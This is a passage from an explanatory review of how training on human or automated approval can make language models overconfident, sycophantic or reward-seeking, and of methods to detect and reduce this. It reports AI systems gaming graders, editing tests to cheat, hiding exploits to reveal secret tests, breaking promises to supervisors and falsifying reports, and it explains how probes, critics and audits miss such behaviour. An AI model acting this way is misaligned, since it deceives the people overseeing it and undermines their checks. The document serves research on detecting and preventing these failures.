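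In one of DeVilling's examples, a user asked a commercial model for the current time in Tokyo and got an answer precise to the minute. When the user pointed out that the model had no access to live data, it apologised and agreed. The exchange is consistent with lying, where the model knew all along that the time was invented, and with bullshitting, where it said whatever suited each moment, including the apology. A confession under questioning is therefore weak evidence that a model knew better when it first answered.

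DeVilling also shows why a model with well-calibrated estimates can still produce bullshit. If a model is 70 per cent confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, its estimates are perfectly calibrated. But if it states all 50 as plain fact, users who trust them will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Similarly, training in the shop experiment changed the assistant's claims much more than its estimates.

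The concept fits only partly. DeVilling says that the truth has no influence on the reward, but Sharma and colleagues found that truthful answers were more likely to win comparisons. Truth therefore has some influence on reward based on approval, and how much depends on how easily evaluators can spot an error.

Another difficulty is that bullshit, as Frankfurt describes it, seems to require an intention. Bullshitters hide what they are doing, since they want their audience to think they are trying to inform. DeVilling avoids this difficulty by locating the insincerity in the system's incentives instead of in anyone's mind. This usefully describes the training, but it leaves open whether the trained model is indifferent to truth in the way a person can be.

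DeVilling says that this indifference to the truth is not deception. A functional account could count the same answer as both indifferent and deceptive, because on that account a false belief that earns a reward is enough for deception.

### Why selection is enough

The argument that training needs no help from a plan has four premises.

1. **Answers vary.** A model that answers the same prompt many times will produce some answers that sound surer, run longer or make more mistakes than others.
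2. **Some of the variation affects scrutiny.** Certain features lead evaluators to check less, or to miss errors when they do check.
3. **Reward follows approval.** If an evaluator misses an error, the answer earns what it would have earned without the error.
4. **Training makes rewarded features more common,** including in answers to new prompts.

If all four premises hold, and the feature doesn't lose more reward in other ways than it gains, it will spread. None of the premises requires the model to plan, or even to be able to represent people. The simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp an object satisfied all four.

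Few would dispute the first premise, though it fails for a trick that the starting model never produces. The third is true almost by construction when the reward comes from people's choices. The covariance formula supports the fourth for the prompts used in training, and the experiments with simulated users show that the learned behaviour can carry over to new prompts.

The second premise is the least certain for any particular feature, since few studies have measured how a feature affects checking.

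Training can favour answers that escape scrutiny without the model planning to satisfy the evaluator, but a model might still have such a plan. Selection favours whatever produces the rewarded behaviour, which could include one.

### Won't a capable model represent its evaluator anyway?

The model will probably intend to satisfy its graders. Language models learn from text that people wrote for particular readers, including exam answers and job applications, so they have plenty of material for learning what graders want. Training on many different tasks also favours this knowledge over habits, because a habit helps only where its trick works, while a model that can work out what each new grader rewards may score well on every task.

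There is evidence that recent models represent their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, from the development of OpenAI's o3. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two checkpoints reasoned in writing about a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts. The paper also reports that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

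Intending to mislead an evaluator takes more than representing one. A doctor may know that patients write reviews and still not choose treatments to please them. Representing the evaluator may also earn a model no extra reward. If the same reassuring phrase pleases every grader, a model that works out what each grader wants earns no more than one that always uses the phrase.

The behavioural selection model, a framework that AI safety researchers published in December 2025, explains why good behaviour in training reveals so little about motives. It treats a model's behaviour as the product of competing internal patterns. A pattern gains influence if the actions it favours lead training to strengthen it. Very different patterns can favour the same actions and so do equally well:

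- **Reward-seeking:** the model sounds assured because it expects its grader to reward that.
- **A long-term aim:** the model wants something else, and sounds assured because a high score will help it reach deployment with its aim intact.
- **A patchwork of habits:** the model sounds assured because assurance earned rewards in similar situations.

A model that tries to be accurate would score slightly worse than all three if evaluators sometimes reward unwarranted confidence. Training might still produce such a model, since it never optimises perfectly and starts from a model with tendencies of its own. The motives lead to different behaviour only when circumstances change.

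| Why the model sounds assured | It learns that its grader rewards doubt | It concludes that nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Still sounds assured | Still sounds assured |
| Reward-seeking | Expresses doubt | Hard to predict |
| Long-term aim | Expresses doubt while a high score is useful | Does whatever serves the aim |
| Accuracy | Sounds as sure as the evidence warrants | Sounds as sure as the evidence warrants |

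The framework doesn't predict which motive a real model will have. That depends partly on which patterns are simplest or quickest for a network to use, and on which models developers discard after testing. The framework also mostly leaves out motives that might develop as a model reasons about its own aims or keeps learning after release.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues studied this contrast experimentally. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader and compared their behaviour.

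The researchers trained each copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

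Early trials revealed a complication. A model that learns that graders like a certain style of code may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to help the user. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party. One copy learned that the grader preferred a feature *f* and the developer preferred its opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If *R* is how often a copy's work shows the feature, the measure is

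$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{developer doesn't}) \;-\; R(\text{developer wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

The gap is positive when the model's answers favour the grader and negative when they favour the developer. A model influenced by neither would score about zero.

One task tested honesty by having a model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

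| o3 checkpoint, without safety training | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. Had the late checkpoint been trying to do what OpenAI's leadership wanted, the gap would have been negative. The late checkpoint's rate of 87 per cent is close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little, while learning that it rewarded honesty nearly stopped the promise-breaking.

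This is reward-seeking, because the model's behaviour changed with its belief about the grader and went against the developer's stated wishes. A learned habit of finishing tasks at any cost should have persisted under both sets of documents. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint's reasoning described its broken promise as "explicit deception". But the model was deceiving the supervisor while trying to satisfy the grader. The test measures whether a model pursues reward, not whether it wants its grader to believe something false.

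A second task, in which a model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern, as did tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, o3's tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to any authority the documents described.

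To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. The researchers also tested models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On the choice between two ways of building a list, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

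The main evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks. The documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't measure, although this would not easily explain why the effect grew during training. The checkpoints had no safety training, so their rates are weak evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released.

The evidence is even more indirect for training on human feedback. Automated code graders often provide clear cues, such as a set of tests, and apply the same standard every time. People disagree with one another and judge partly by impression, so their judgments may be harder for a model to predict. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might rely on simple rules for satisfying users in conversation but reason about its grader on tasks that resemble its training. Their experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking,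 but nobody has yet used the experiment to test whether a model sounds confident because it believes that human evaluators reward confidence.

### Habit or pursuit of approval?

In 2026 AI researchers and users argued over which explanation fits the overstated reports of success that Greenblatt and others had described. One side held that these reports are habits. Users complain that models such as Claude Fable 5 can agree that a stock phrase is annoying, explain exactly why, and then use it again. A model pursuing the user's approval would drop the phrase. On this view, overstating success is a similar reflex that was rewarded in training and persists where it no longer works.

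This evidence is weaker than it looks. The model can learn from a complaint what the user wants, but a reward-seeker cares about what its grader wants. It would also keep using the phrase if it believed that some grader still liked it. The experiment on o3 separates the two explanations because it changes what the model believes about the grader.

People who think models pursue approval point to that experiment, and to cheating that adapts to circumstances, which a fixed reflex would hardly produce. For example, Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its interim submissions to reveal details of a task's secret tests.

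Defenders of the habit view accept this evidence but argue that it applies only to some situations. They say a task with a clear goal and a score resembles training and leads the model to pursue reward, while an ordinary conversation about software design does not. One participant in the debate described informal trials in which a model told to raise a numerical score exploited the score's flaws. When the same model received the scoring criteria as guidance, without a score, it came much closer to what the user wanted. Critics replied that models also cheat in everyday coding, and that "it depends on the situation" is a much weaker claim than the defenders' original one. Others thought supervision was the important difference, since models seem to cheat more on long tasks when nobody is checking in.

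Habit and intent are also less distinct than the debate suggests. A habit can depend on subtle cues, such as users' favourite colours in Williams and colleagues' experiment, and what looks like a habit may depend on a representation of the grader. When Anthropic suppressed such representations in Claude Fable 5, the model's training reward fell and its behaviour changed, though mostly in superficial habits of style and presentation.

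Reward-seeking and habit probably each explain some behaviour. The evidence for reward-seeking is strongest on coding tasks with automated graders. Habit is the simpler explanation for an assured or flattering tone in conversation, and no experiment has yet shown that it is insufficient.

### What depends on the answer

A learned habit and reward-seeking should lead to different failures. A habit should persist even where it is useless, and training against it should weaken it without the model looking for a substitute. A model that seeks reward may try another trick within the same task when one stops working. Repeated training can also produce a similar switch without any reward-seeking, which may be what happened when Williams and colleagues' booking assistant began to talk users out of booking.

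A habit is also easier to find, because it should appear in tests much as it does in use. Smith and colleagues make this point about sycophancy, which developers can measure from behaviour and reduce with ordinary training. A model that deceives strategically might behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. Smith and colleagues also warn that a detector built for strategic deception could miss habits entirely, since the two may have little in common inside the model.

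Blame also depends on intent, but mostly on people's intent. Ward and colleagues distinguish direct intent, which covers only outcomes that someone wants, from indirect intent, which also includes side effects that they know are almost certain. Developers who train on approval usually want better answers, so they don't directly intend to make errors harder to notice. But if they have evidence that their evaluators regularly miss confident errors and train on those evaluators' judgements anyway, they can foresee the result, and the model's lack of intent would not excuse them.

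## How can the behaviour be detected?

A single answer seldom shows whether training favoured it for escaping scrutiny, so researchers compare how people judge many answers from before and after training, examine which features receive high reward, or look inside the model. Tests with human evaluators give the strongest evidence, because only they show whether errors have become harder to catch. Inspecting the reward takes fewer resources, and developers can do it before training starts, but it identifies features that training might strengthen rather than errors that people will miss.

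### Comparing approval with correctness

The most direct test uses questions with known answers. People judge answers from the model before and after training on human feedback, without knowing which version wrote them, and researchers compare their judgments with the known answers. In a made-up example, each version answers the same 400 questions and gets the same 160 wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
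|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 240 (60%) | 240 (60%) |
| Correct answers approved | 216 of 240 (90%) | 216 of 240 (90%) |
| Wrong answers approved | 64 of 160 (40%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
| All answers approved | 280 (70%) | 312 (78%) |
| Wrong answers checked | 80% | 80% |
| Checks of wrong answers that found the error | 75% | 50% |

Approval rises by 8 points while accuracy stays flat, and the whole rise comes from wrong answers. The last two rows require a log of what evaluators did, such as the links they opened and the tests they ran. Here the evaluators checked as much as before but found less.

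Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, since the false positive rate could otherwise rise merely because training had corrected the errors that evaluators would have caught.

The test needs more questions as models improve. With 160 wrong answers from each version, the 20-point rise has a margin of error of about 11 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 740 wrong answers from each version. A model that gets 40 per cent of questions wrong produces that many in 1,850 questions, but one that gets 5 per cent wrong needs nearly 15,000, and people have to judge the answers.

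Questions with known answers may also differ from the tasks that matter most. An answer key exists because someone was able to establish the answer, as readers with no time limit did for Wen and colleagues' passages. People rely on a model more when nobody has done that work, for instance when they ask for advice on an unusual legal problem. They might be warier in such cases, or they might have little except the answer's tone to judge it by. Having experts review a sample of these answers would help, but experts can miss errors too.

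Researchers can make the comparison without knowing in advance which feature misleads people, and the result doesn't depend on whether the model intends anything.

### Planting errors

Researchers can also insert an error into a sound answer and see whether evaluators catch it. They don't need a complete answer key, as long as they know the inserted step is wrong.

Researchers can isolate the effect of one feature on checking by planting errors. They could put the faulty savings sum into a plain answer and into one that compliments the user, then show each version to 100 randomly chosen people. If 60 people caught the error in the plain version and 45 caught it in the other, the compliment probably caused the difference. Recording who redid the sum would show whether the compliment reduced checking or made the checks less effective.

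Software testers plant errors to estimate how many real ones reviewers have missed, a technique called error seeding. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the planted errors and also find 30 real ones, the estimated total is 30 / 0.6 = 50 real errors, so they missed 20. This estimate is reliable only if real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. That may not be true after training on approval, because the errors that remain are disproportionately ones that evaluators overlook. If the reviewers caught only 30 per cent of the real errors, the total is 100 and they missed 70.

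A high catch rate on planted errors is only weak evidence that evaluators would catch the trained model's own errors. Errors copied from the model's wrong answers would make a fairer test, but identifying those requires questions with known answers. Evaluators who expect planted errors may also check more carefully than usual.

### Changing one feature and recording the reward

A reward model can score any text, so researchers can write two versions of an answer that differ only in tone, praise or hedging and compare the scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models this way, including one that led a public leaderboard. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers they knew to be correct or wrong. A good reward model should lower the score when this hedge is added to a correct answer and raise it when the hedge is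 added to a wrong one.

All five models preferred the unhedged wrong answer. Hedging a correct answer also made the models less accurate at choosing it over a wrong one, by 22.6 per cent on average. So reward models trained on more recent data still penalise doubt, as did the older one that Zhou and colleagues tested, and they do so even when the doubt is justified.

The researchers then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. They kept only questions on which the reward model had ranked the right answer first when the prompt contained no suggestion.

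| Reward model | Preferred the user's answer when it was wrong | Preferred the user's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The right-hand column helps to separate sycophancy from instability. Every figure there would be 100 per cent without a suggestion, so a lower figure means that a correct suggestion sometimes led the model to prefer a wrong answer. This happened on 40 per cent of questions with DeBERTa, the oldest model, so the 63 per cent of cases in which it sided with a mistaken user may reflect general unreliability as much as sycophancy. With Skywork-Qwen-8B it happened on only 4 per cent of questions, too few to explain why the model sided with a mistaken user in 24 per cent of cases.

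*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's instead of with an answer key. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more sycophantic or vaguer. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The reward models' preferences conflicted with the majority's in 39.4 per cent of cases on average, where chance would give about 50 per cent. For jargon and vagueness the figure was over 50 per cent, because the models favoured these features much more than people did.

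The results for sycophancy were different. People chose the sycophantic versions roughly 50 per cent of the time, and the reward models did so about as often. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose them about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Developers who replace human evaluators with such judges could therefore reward flattery more often.

The two studies measure different gaps. Comparing a reward model with people shows where it departs from human judgement, which is the gap between the training reward and the human reward. If a feature misled people and the reward model equally, they would agree and the comparison would miss the error. Fein and colleagues could detect such a shared error because they knew the right answers, but this limited most of their tests to questions with a right answer.

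### How many pairs are enough?

With 100 pairs, a rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Some ready-made tools use far fewer pairs. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library whose built-in tests contain one to three pairs per feature. In a test with two pairs, one reward model appeared to penalise confidence strongly and another appeared to reward it just as strongly.

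The library reports Cohen's *d*, an average difference divided by a measure of spread. This ratio is very unstable in samples this small. If two edits raise the score by 1.0 and 1.2 points, dividing their average by their standard deviation gives 7.8. If they raise it by 0.2 and 2.0 points, the average is the same but the result is 0.9. The library's test for repetition has only one pair, so the spread is zero and the reported effect is infinite. Nadaf calls the built-in sets diagnostic rather than statistical and recommends that users supply their own.

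Testing one feature at a time can also miss problems that appear in other features. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment in which a length penalty made a model's answers shorter, as intended, but training then made the model overconfident and its factual accuracy fell. A developer who measured only length would have judged the penalty a success. The paper also examines a published correction that removed the link between length and reward on the answers used to test it. When the researchers used the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers, the bias returned in three of four reward models. Tests should therefore cover several features at once and include the kind of answers that optimisation selects.

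### Finding features that nobody suspected

Paired edits require researchers to guess which feature to change. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven preference datasets for influential features without guessing them first. They represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and subtracted one list from the other in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, on these differences. For each dataset it had 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair.

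A language model described each feature after reading five pairs in which the feature was prominent, and the researchers tested the description on 300 other pairs. Finally, they estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. These are some of the features related to confidence and criticism.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
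|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits criticism | +12 | 10% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |

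The preference for definite answers depends on the setting. Annotators for PRISM, who discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, preferred neutrality but disliked answers that declined to give any opinion. A developer who mixes datasets from different settings cannot assume that the reward for confidence will be the same in each.

The features explain much, but not all, of what annotators chose. They predicted choices with a score of 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5 and a reward model trained on the same data scored 0.77. In a sample where annotators had explained their choices, 60 per cent of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being compared, against 33 per cent for random inactive features.

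This analysis cannot show that annotators missed errors. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, so they could not check the annotators' choices against the truth. The HH-RLHF feature also covers both honest doubt and evasion, and annotators may have had good reason to reject the evasive answers. The method is most useful for suggesting what to test next, and it needs only the preference data, not access to a model's internals.

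In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) looked for biases in a reward model instead of in its training data. A language model read answers with their scores and proposed features that might explain high scores. Other models rewrote answers to add or remove each feature. The search kept features that raised the reward but that a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated unfavourably, and then tried variations on them. They ran it on Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that Fein and colleagues tested. Across 20 subject areas, it produced 17 candidates, 10 of which passed a strict test on new prompts.

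The reward model often scored an answer higher when it had extra spaces between words. When users asked about events that had never happened, it also gave higher scores to answers containing a quotation attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues then tested invented details more generally and found that they raised the score by 2.5 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer with that lead wins 93 per cent of comparisons, but the judge preferred the invented version only 16 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues speculate that rewards like this help to explain why the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment became more convincing. The made-up statistics in that experiment fit this explanation.

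The researchers added artificial biases to a reward model to see what the search might miss. The step that proposes features worked best when a feature appeared in many of the sampled answers but not in nearly all of them. Training also acts most strongly on features that vary between answers, so the search tends to find the features that training affects most. But it may miss a rare feature that strong optimisation would eventually make common.

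The judge is the main weakness when the aim is to detect answers that escape scrutiny. If a confident tone misled the judge as well as the reward model, the judge would not flag it and the search would discard the feature. Wang and colleagues also point out that a policy may never learn some of these biases, because its ordinary answers are so unlike the text that triggers them.

### Looking inside the model

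An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. Developers hope probes can reveal misleading answers even when the text looks sound. To test this, Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that had worked on a model whose planted backdoor made it write flawed programs whenever a particular signal appeared in the prompt.

The original probe needed only two examples, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. Subtracting the activations for the true answer from those for the false one gives a direction, and a new program's suspicion score is how far its activations lie along that direction. On the backdoored model, the probe's AUROC was 99.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed program gets a higher suspicion score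 than a randomly chosen sound one.

On the model that Wen and colleagues had trained, their probe did little better than guessing. They had tried to improve it by adding a small neural network, and they reported the best score from many combinations of settings, so a poor choice of settings is an unlikely explanation. There are at least three others:

- **The backdoor may have made detection easy.** The backdoored model behaved in two sharply different ways depending on a signal. The probe may have detected that switch rather than the flaws in the code, and ordinary training creates no such switch.
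- **The trained model may not have known that its answers were wrong.** It was a small model working on hard problems, some of which the training code had cut short, and activations can hardly reveal an error that the model had no means of recognising.
- **The behaviour may have been a habit.** A model that always argues fluently may process its right and wrong answers in much the same way.

If the model didn't know that its answers were wrong, a better probe for dishonesty would not help. Such a probe might still work on Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant, which contradicted a product table in its own prompt. Testing probes on a model like this would show whether they fail on all behaviour learned from feedback or only on errors that the model cannot recognise.

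A probe can also look for a feature of the answer, such as hedging, instead of a sign that the model thinks the answer false. Such a probe doesn't require the model to intend anything. Fein and colleagues built probes of this kind for their reward models. They averaged the activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain answers, and scaled the result to get a direction **p** of length one. They then removed that direction from the activations **h** before the model computed its score:

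$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

With α = 1, this removes everything along **p**. The penalty for hedging should then shrink if it depends mainly on that direction, and it did shrink in all five models. After the change, the models tended to prefer plain answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1 per cent.

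The same approach failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct users or causing other harm. They conclude that the activations mix undeserved agreement with useful signals. A simple probe can therefore detect hedging more easily than it can distinguish flattery from deserved agreement. These results are for reward models, so they don't show whether a probe could detect a trained policy misleading someone.

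Nadaf's results suggest further caution about explanations drawn from a model's internals. In two reward models, the components that appeared to contribute most to a score were not the ones that mattered most when Nadaf swapped activations between a good answer and a bad one. In one example, the last layers seemed to supply most of the score, but swapping their activations had almost no effect, while swapping the first layers' activations had a large effect. Nadaf ran this test on only one pair of answers per category, but the mismatch appeared in both models.

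### Turning a learned strategy into written instructions

Reinforcement learning stores what it learns in billions of numbers that nobody can read. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) instead raise the reward by rewriting a model's system prompt, so the strategy for earning it appears in plain English. They use an existing method, GEPA. One model attempts a batch of tasks under the current prompt. A second, stronger model reads the attempts and their rewards and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt earns a higher reward on the same batch, it joins a pool of candidates for further revision.

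Biddulph and Carroll tested the method on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

- **Hinted questions:** half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward went to the hinted answer.
- **Targeted sycophancy:** the reward favoured agreeing with a delusional idea if the user trusted AI uncritically, and correcting the idea if the user was sceptical.
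- **Word chains:** the model linked words through common phrases and had to list possible objections to each link. The grader read these objections too, so admitting a weakness could lower the score.

The word chains come closest to deflecting scrutiny. For the chain from "deep" to "nowhere", an honest answer went through "down" and included the caveat that "down nowhere" is not a standard phrase. A misleading answer went through "in" and included the claim that "nowhere in" is a valid expression. Leaving out an honest caveat makes the grader less likely to find the fault, which lowers *d*.

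When an optimised prompt led the model to exploit the reward often, the prompt usually described the trick clearly. Another model could detect the trick more reliably from the prompt than from the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning, which often exploited the reward without mentioning it. Two people labelled 120 examples each to check these automated judgements, which matched their labels in 88 per cent of cases. Deleting the instructions that described the trick also reduced the exploitation and improved the answers by the researchers' own standard.

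The method needs access to the reward but not to a model's internals or, in principle, an answer key. It also works if the model has no intentions, since it reveals which strategies earn a high reward. It is less clear whether it works when nobody already suspects that the reward can be exploited. In most of the experiments, Biddulph and Carroll told the stronger model to look for ways to exploit the reward, because it was reluctant to suggest any. An additional analysis suggests that, even without this instruction, the prompts remained easier to monitor than written reasoning.

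A more serious limit is that an optimised prompt can omit behaviour the model already shows, because an instruction to do it would add nothing. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised its own answers under any prompt, so the optimised prompts didn't include an instruction against self-criticism. Likewise, if a model already sounds too sure of itself, an optimised prompt might not mention confidence, even though further training would reinforce the overconfidence.

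The optimised prompts also got less reward than reinforcement learning on two of the three tasks, so they may miss strategies that training would find. Examples from a policy already trained on the task helped the stronger model in some cases. All the tricks were simple enough to carry out without step-by-step reasoning, and one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, carried out all of them.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

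An audit tests whether investigators can find a problem when they don't know what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model for such an audit. They trained it on documents describing supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

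Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three of them had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the hidden objective. They searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways, and used sparse autoencoders to examine its activations. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not identify the objective.

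The result shows that an audit can succeed without an answer key or a specific suspicion, but it is weaker evidence that audits can find behaviour that arises by accident. The researchers had installed an objective on purpose, and the training data contained documents that described the biases. If a model had merely acquired a reassuring tone from thousands of comparisons, auditors would have no such documents to find. The study also involved only four teams and one model, which is too few to estimate a general success rate.

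### What each method needs

| Method | Known answers | Model internals | A suspicion of what to look for | Works if the model has no intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval against correctness | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Planted errors | Only for the planted error | No | For the type of error | Yes |
| Paired edits | To detect errors that people share | No, only reward scores | Yes | Yes |
| Feature analysis of preference data | No | No | No | Yes |
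| Automated search of a reward model | No, but a reliable judge | No, only reward scores | No | Yes |
| Probe for a feature | No, but labelled examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probe for dishonesty | To test the probe | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Prompt optimisation | No, if a reward already exists | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Open-ended audit | No | It helped | No | Untested on such a model |

The methods work best in sequence. Feature analysis or an automated search can suggest, for example, that invented quotations raise the reward. Paired edits can then measure how much they raise it before training begins. Planting the same error in answers with and without an invented quotation would show whether the quotation makes people check less or miss the error more often. After training, comparing approval with correctness would show whether the model had learned to win approval this way. If it had,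 a test like Højmark and colleagues', which changes what a model believes about its grader, could help to show whether the model was acting out of habit or trying to please the grader.

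## How can training be changed so that it stops favouring the behaviour?

Developers can give evaluators more help, ask for their judgement later, correct the reward for a known bias, or add a signal that doesn't depend on the evaluators' impressions. Each can reduce the advantage of deflecting scrutiny, but training may still reward answers whose faults the new method misses. These methods work best where someone can eventually establish the truth.

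Better checks may not be enough, as the made-up example of the assured tone shows. A tool could raise the chance that a check finds an error from 0.75 to 0.95. If evaluators still used it less often on assured answers, the tone's lead in approval would grow from 0.09 to 0.114. If they had to use it on every answer, the tone would no longer reduce checking and the lead would disappear.

### More information, more time and AI critics

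The simplest remedy is to show evaluators and reward models the material they need, as the repaired version of Wen and colleagues' reading task did. Giving evaluators more time is less dependable. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers with a median of five years' Python experience to review ChatGPT's code. The reviewers took about 50 minutes per answer and could run the code, yet an AI critic caught substantially more of the bugs that contractors had planted than they did.

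The critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out faults in an answer. Its training also used human ratings, so it could have learned to write convincing complaints about faults that didn't exist. To make this less likely, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code, described them, and then rated critiques of the altered code. This way they knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

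McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24 per cent of cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. A second annotator working without critiques rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the critic because it includes only the answers the critic flagged, but flagging them is itself useful when reviewers' time is expensive.

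The critic also invented bugs and complained about trivia more often than people did. People who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. Because of the expense, the researchers didn't train a policy on the improved judgements, so the experiment doesn't show that critics lead to less misleading models. They warn that a critic might remove some human biases and add consistent new ones.

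How a critic presents its findings matters as well, because its verdict can itself deflect scrutiny. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check sentences from Gemini's answers with help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, people working alone were right 69.3 per cent of the time. Seeing its search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3 per cent. When people also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did much better if the verdict was right but significantly worse if it was wrong, and the overall gain was not significant.

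One method used the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident, and otherwise a majority vote of people shown evidence. This was 91.3 per cent accurate on all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7 per cent for the fact-checker alone. After the raters had practised, however, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and evidence no longer helped significantly. Showing them everything, including the verdict and a confidence score, now made them less accurate.

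More recent studies also found that people adopt an AI's correct suggestions more readily than they catch its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, on questions where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent overall. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos.

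Better critics may also make evaluators more alike. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study by Kim and others in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from Nature journals. GPT-5.2's reviews scored 60.0 per cent on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, against 48.2 per cent for the top-rated human review. But its individual criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) adds that a detailed AI critique can influence which issues human supervisors attend to. If every evaluator relies on the same critic, an error it misses may escape them all. A good critic misses fewer errors, but training can still favour those it does miss.

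### Debate

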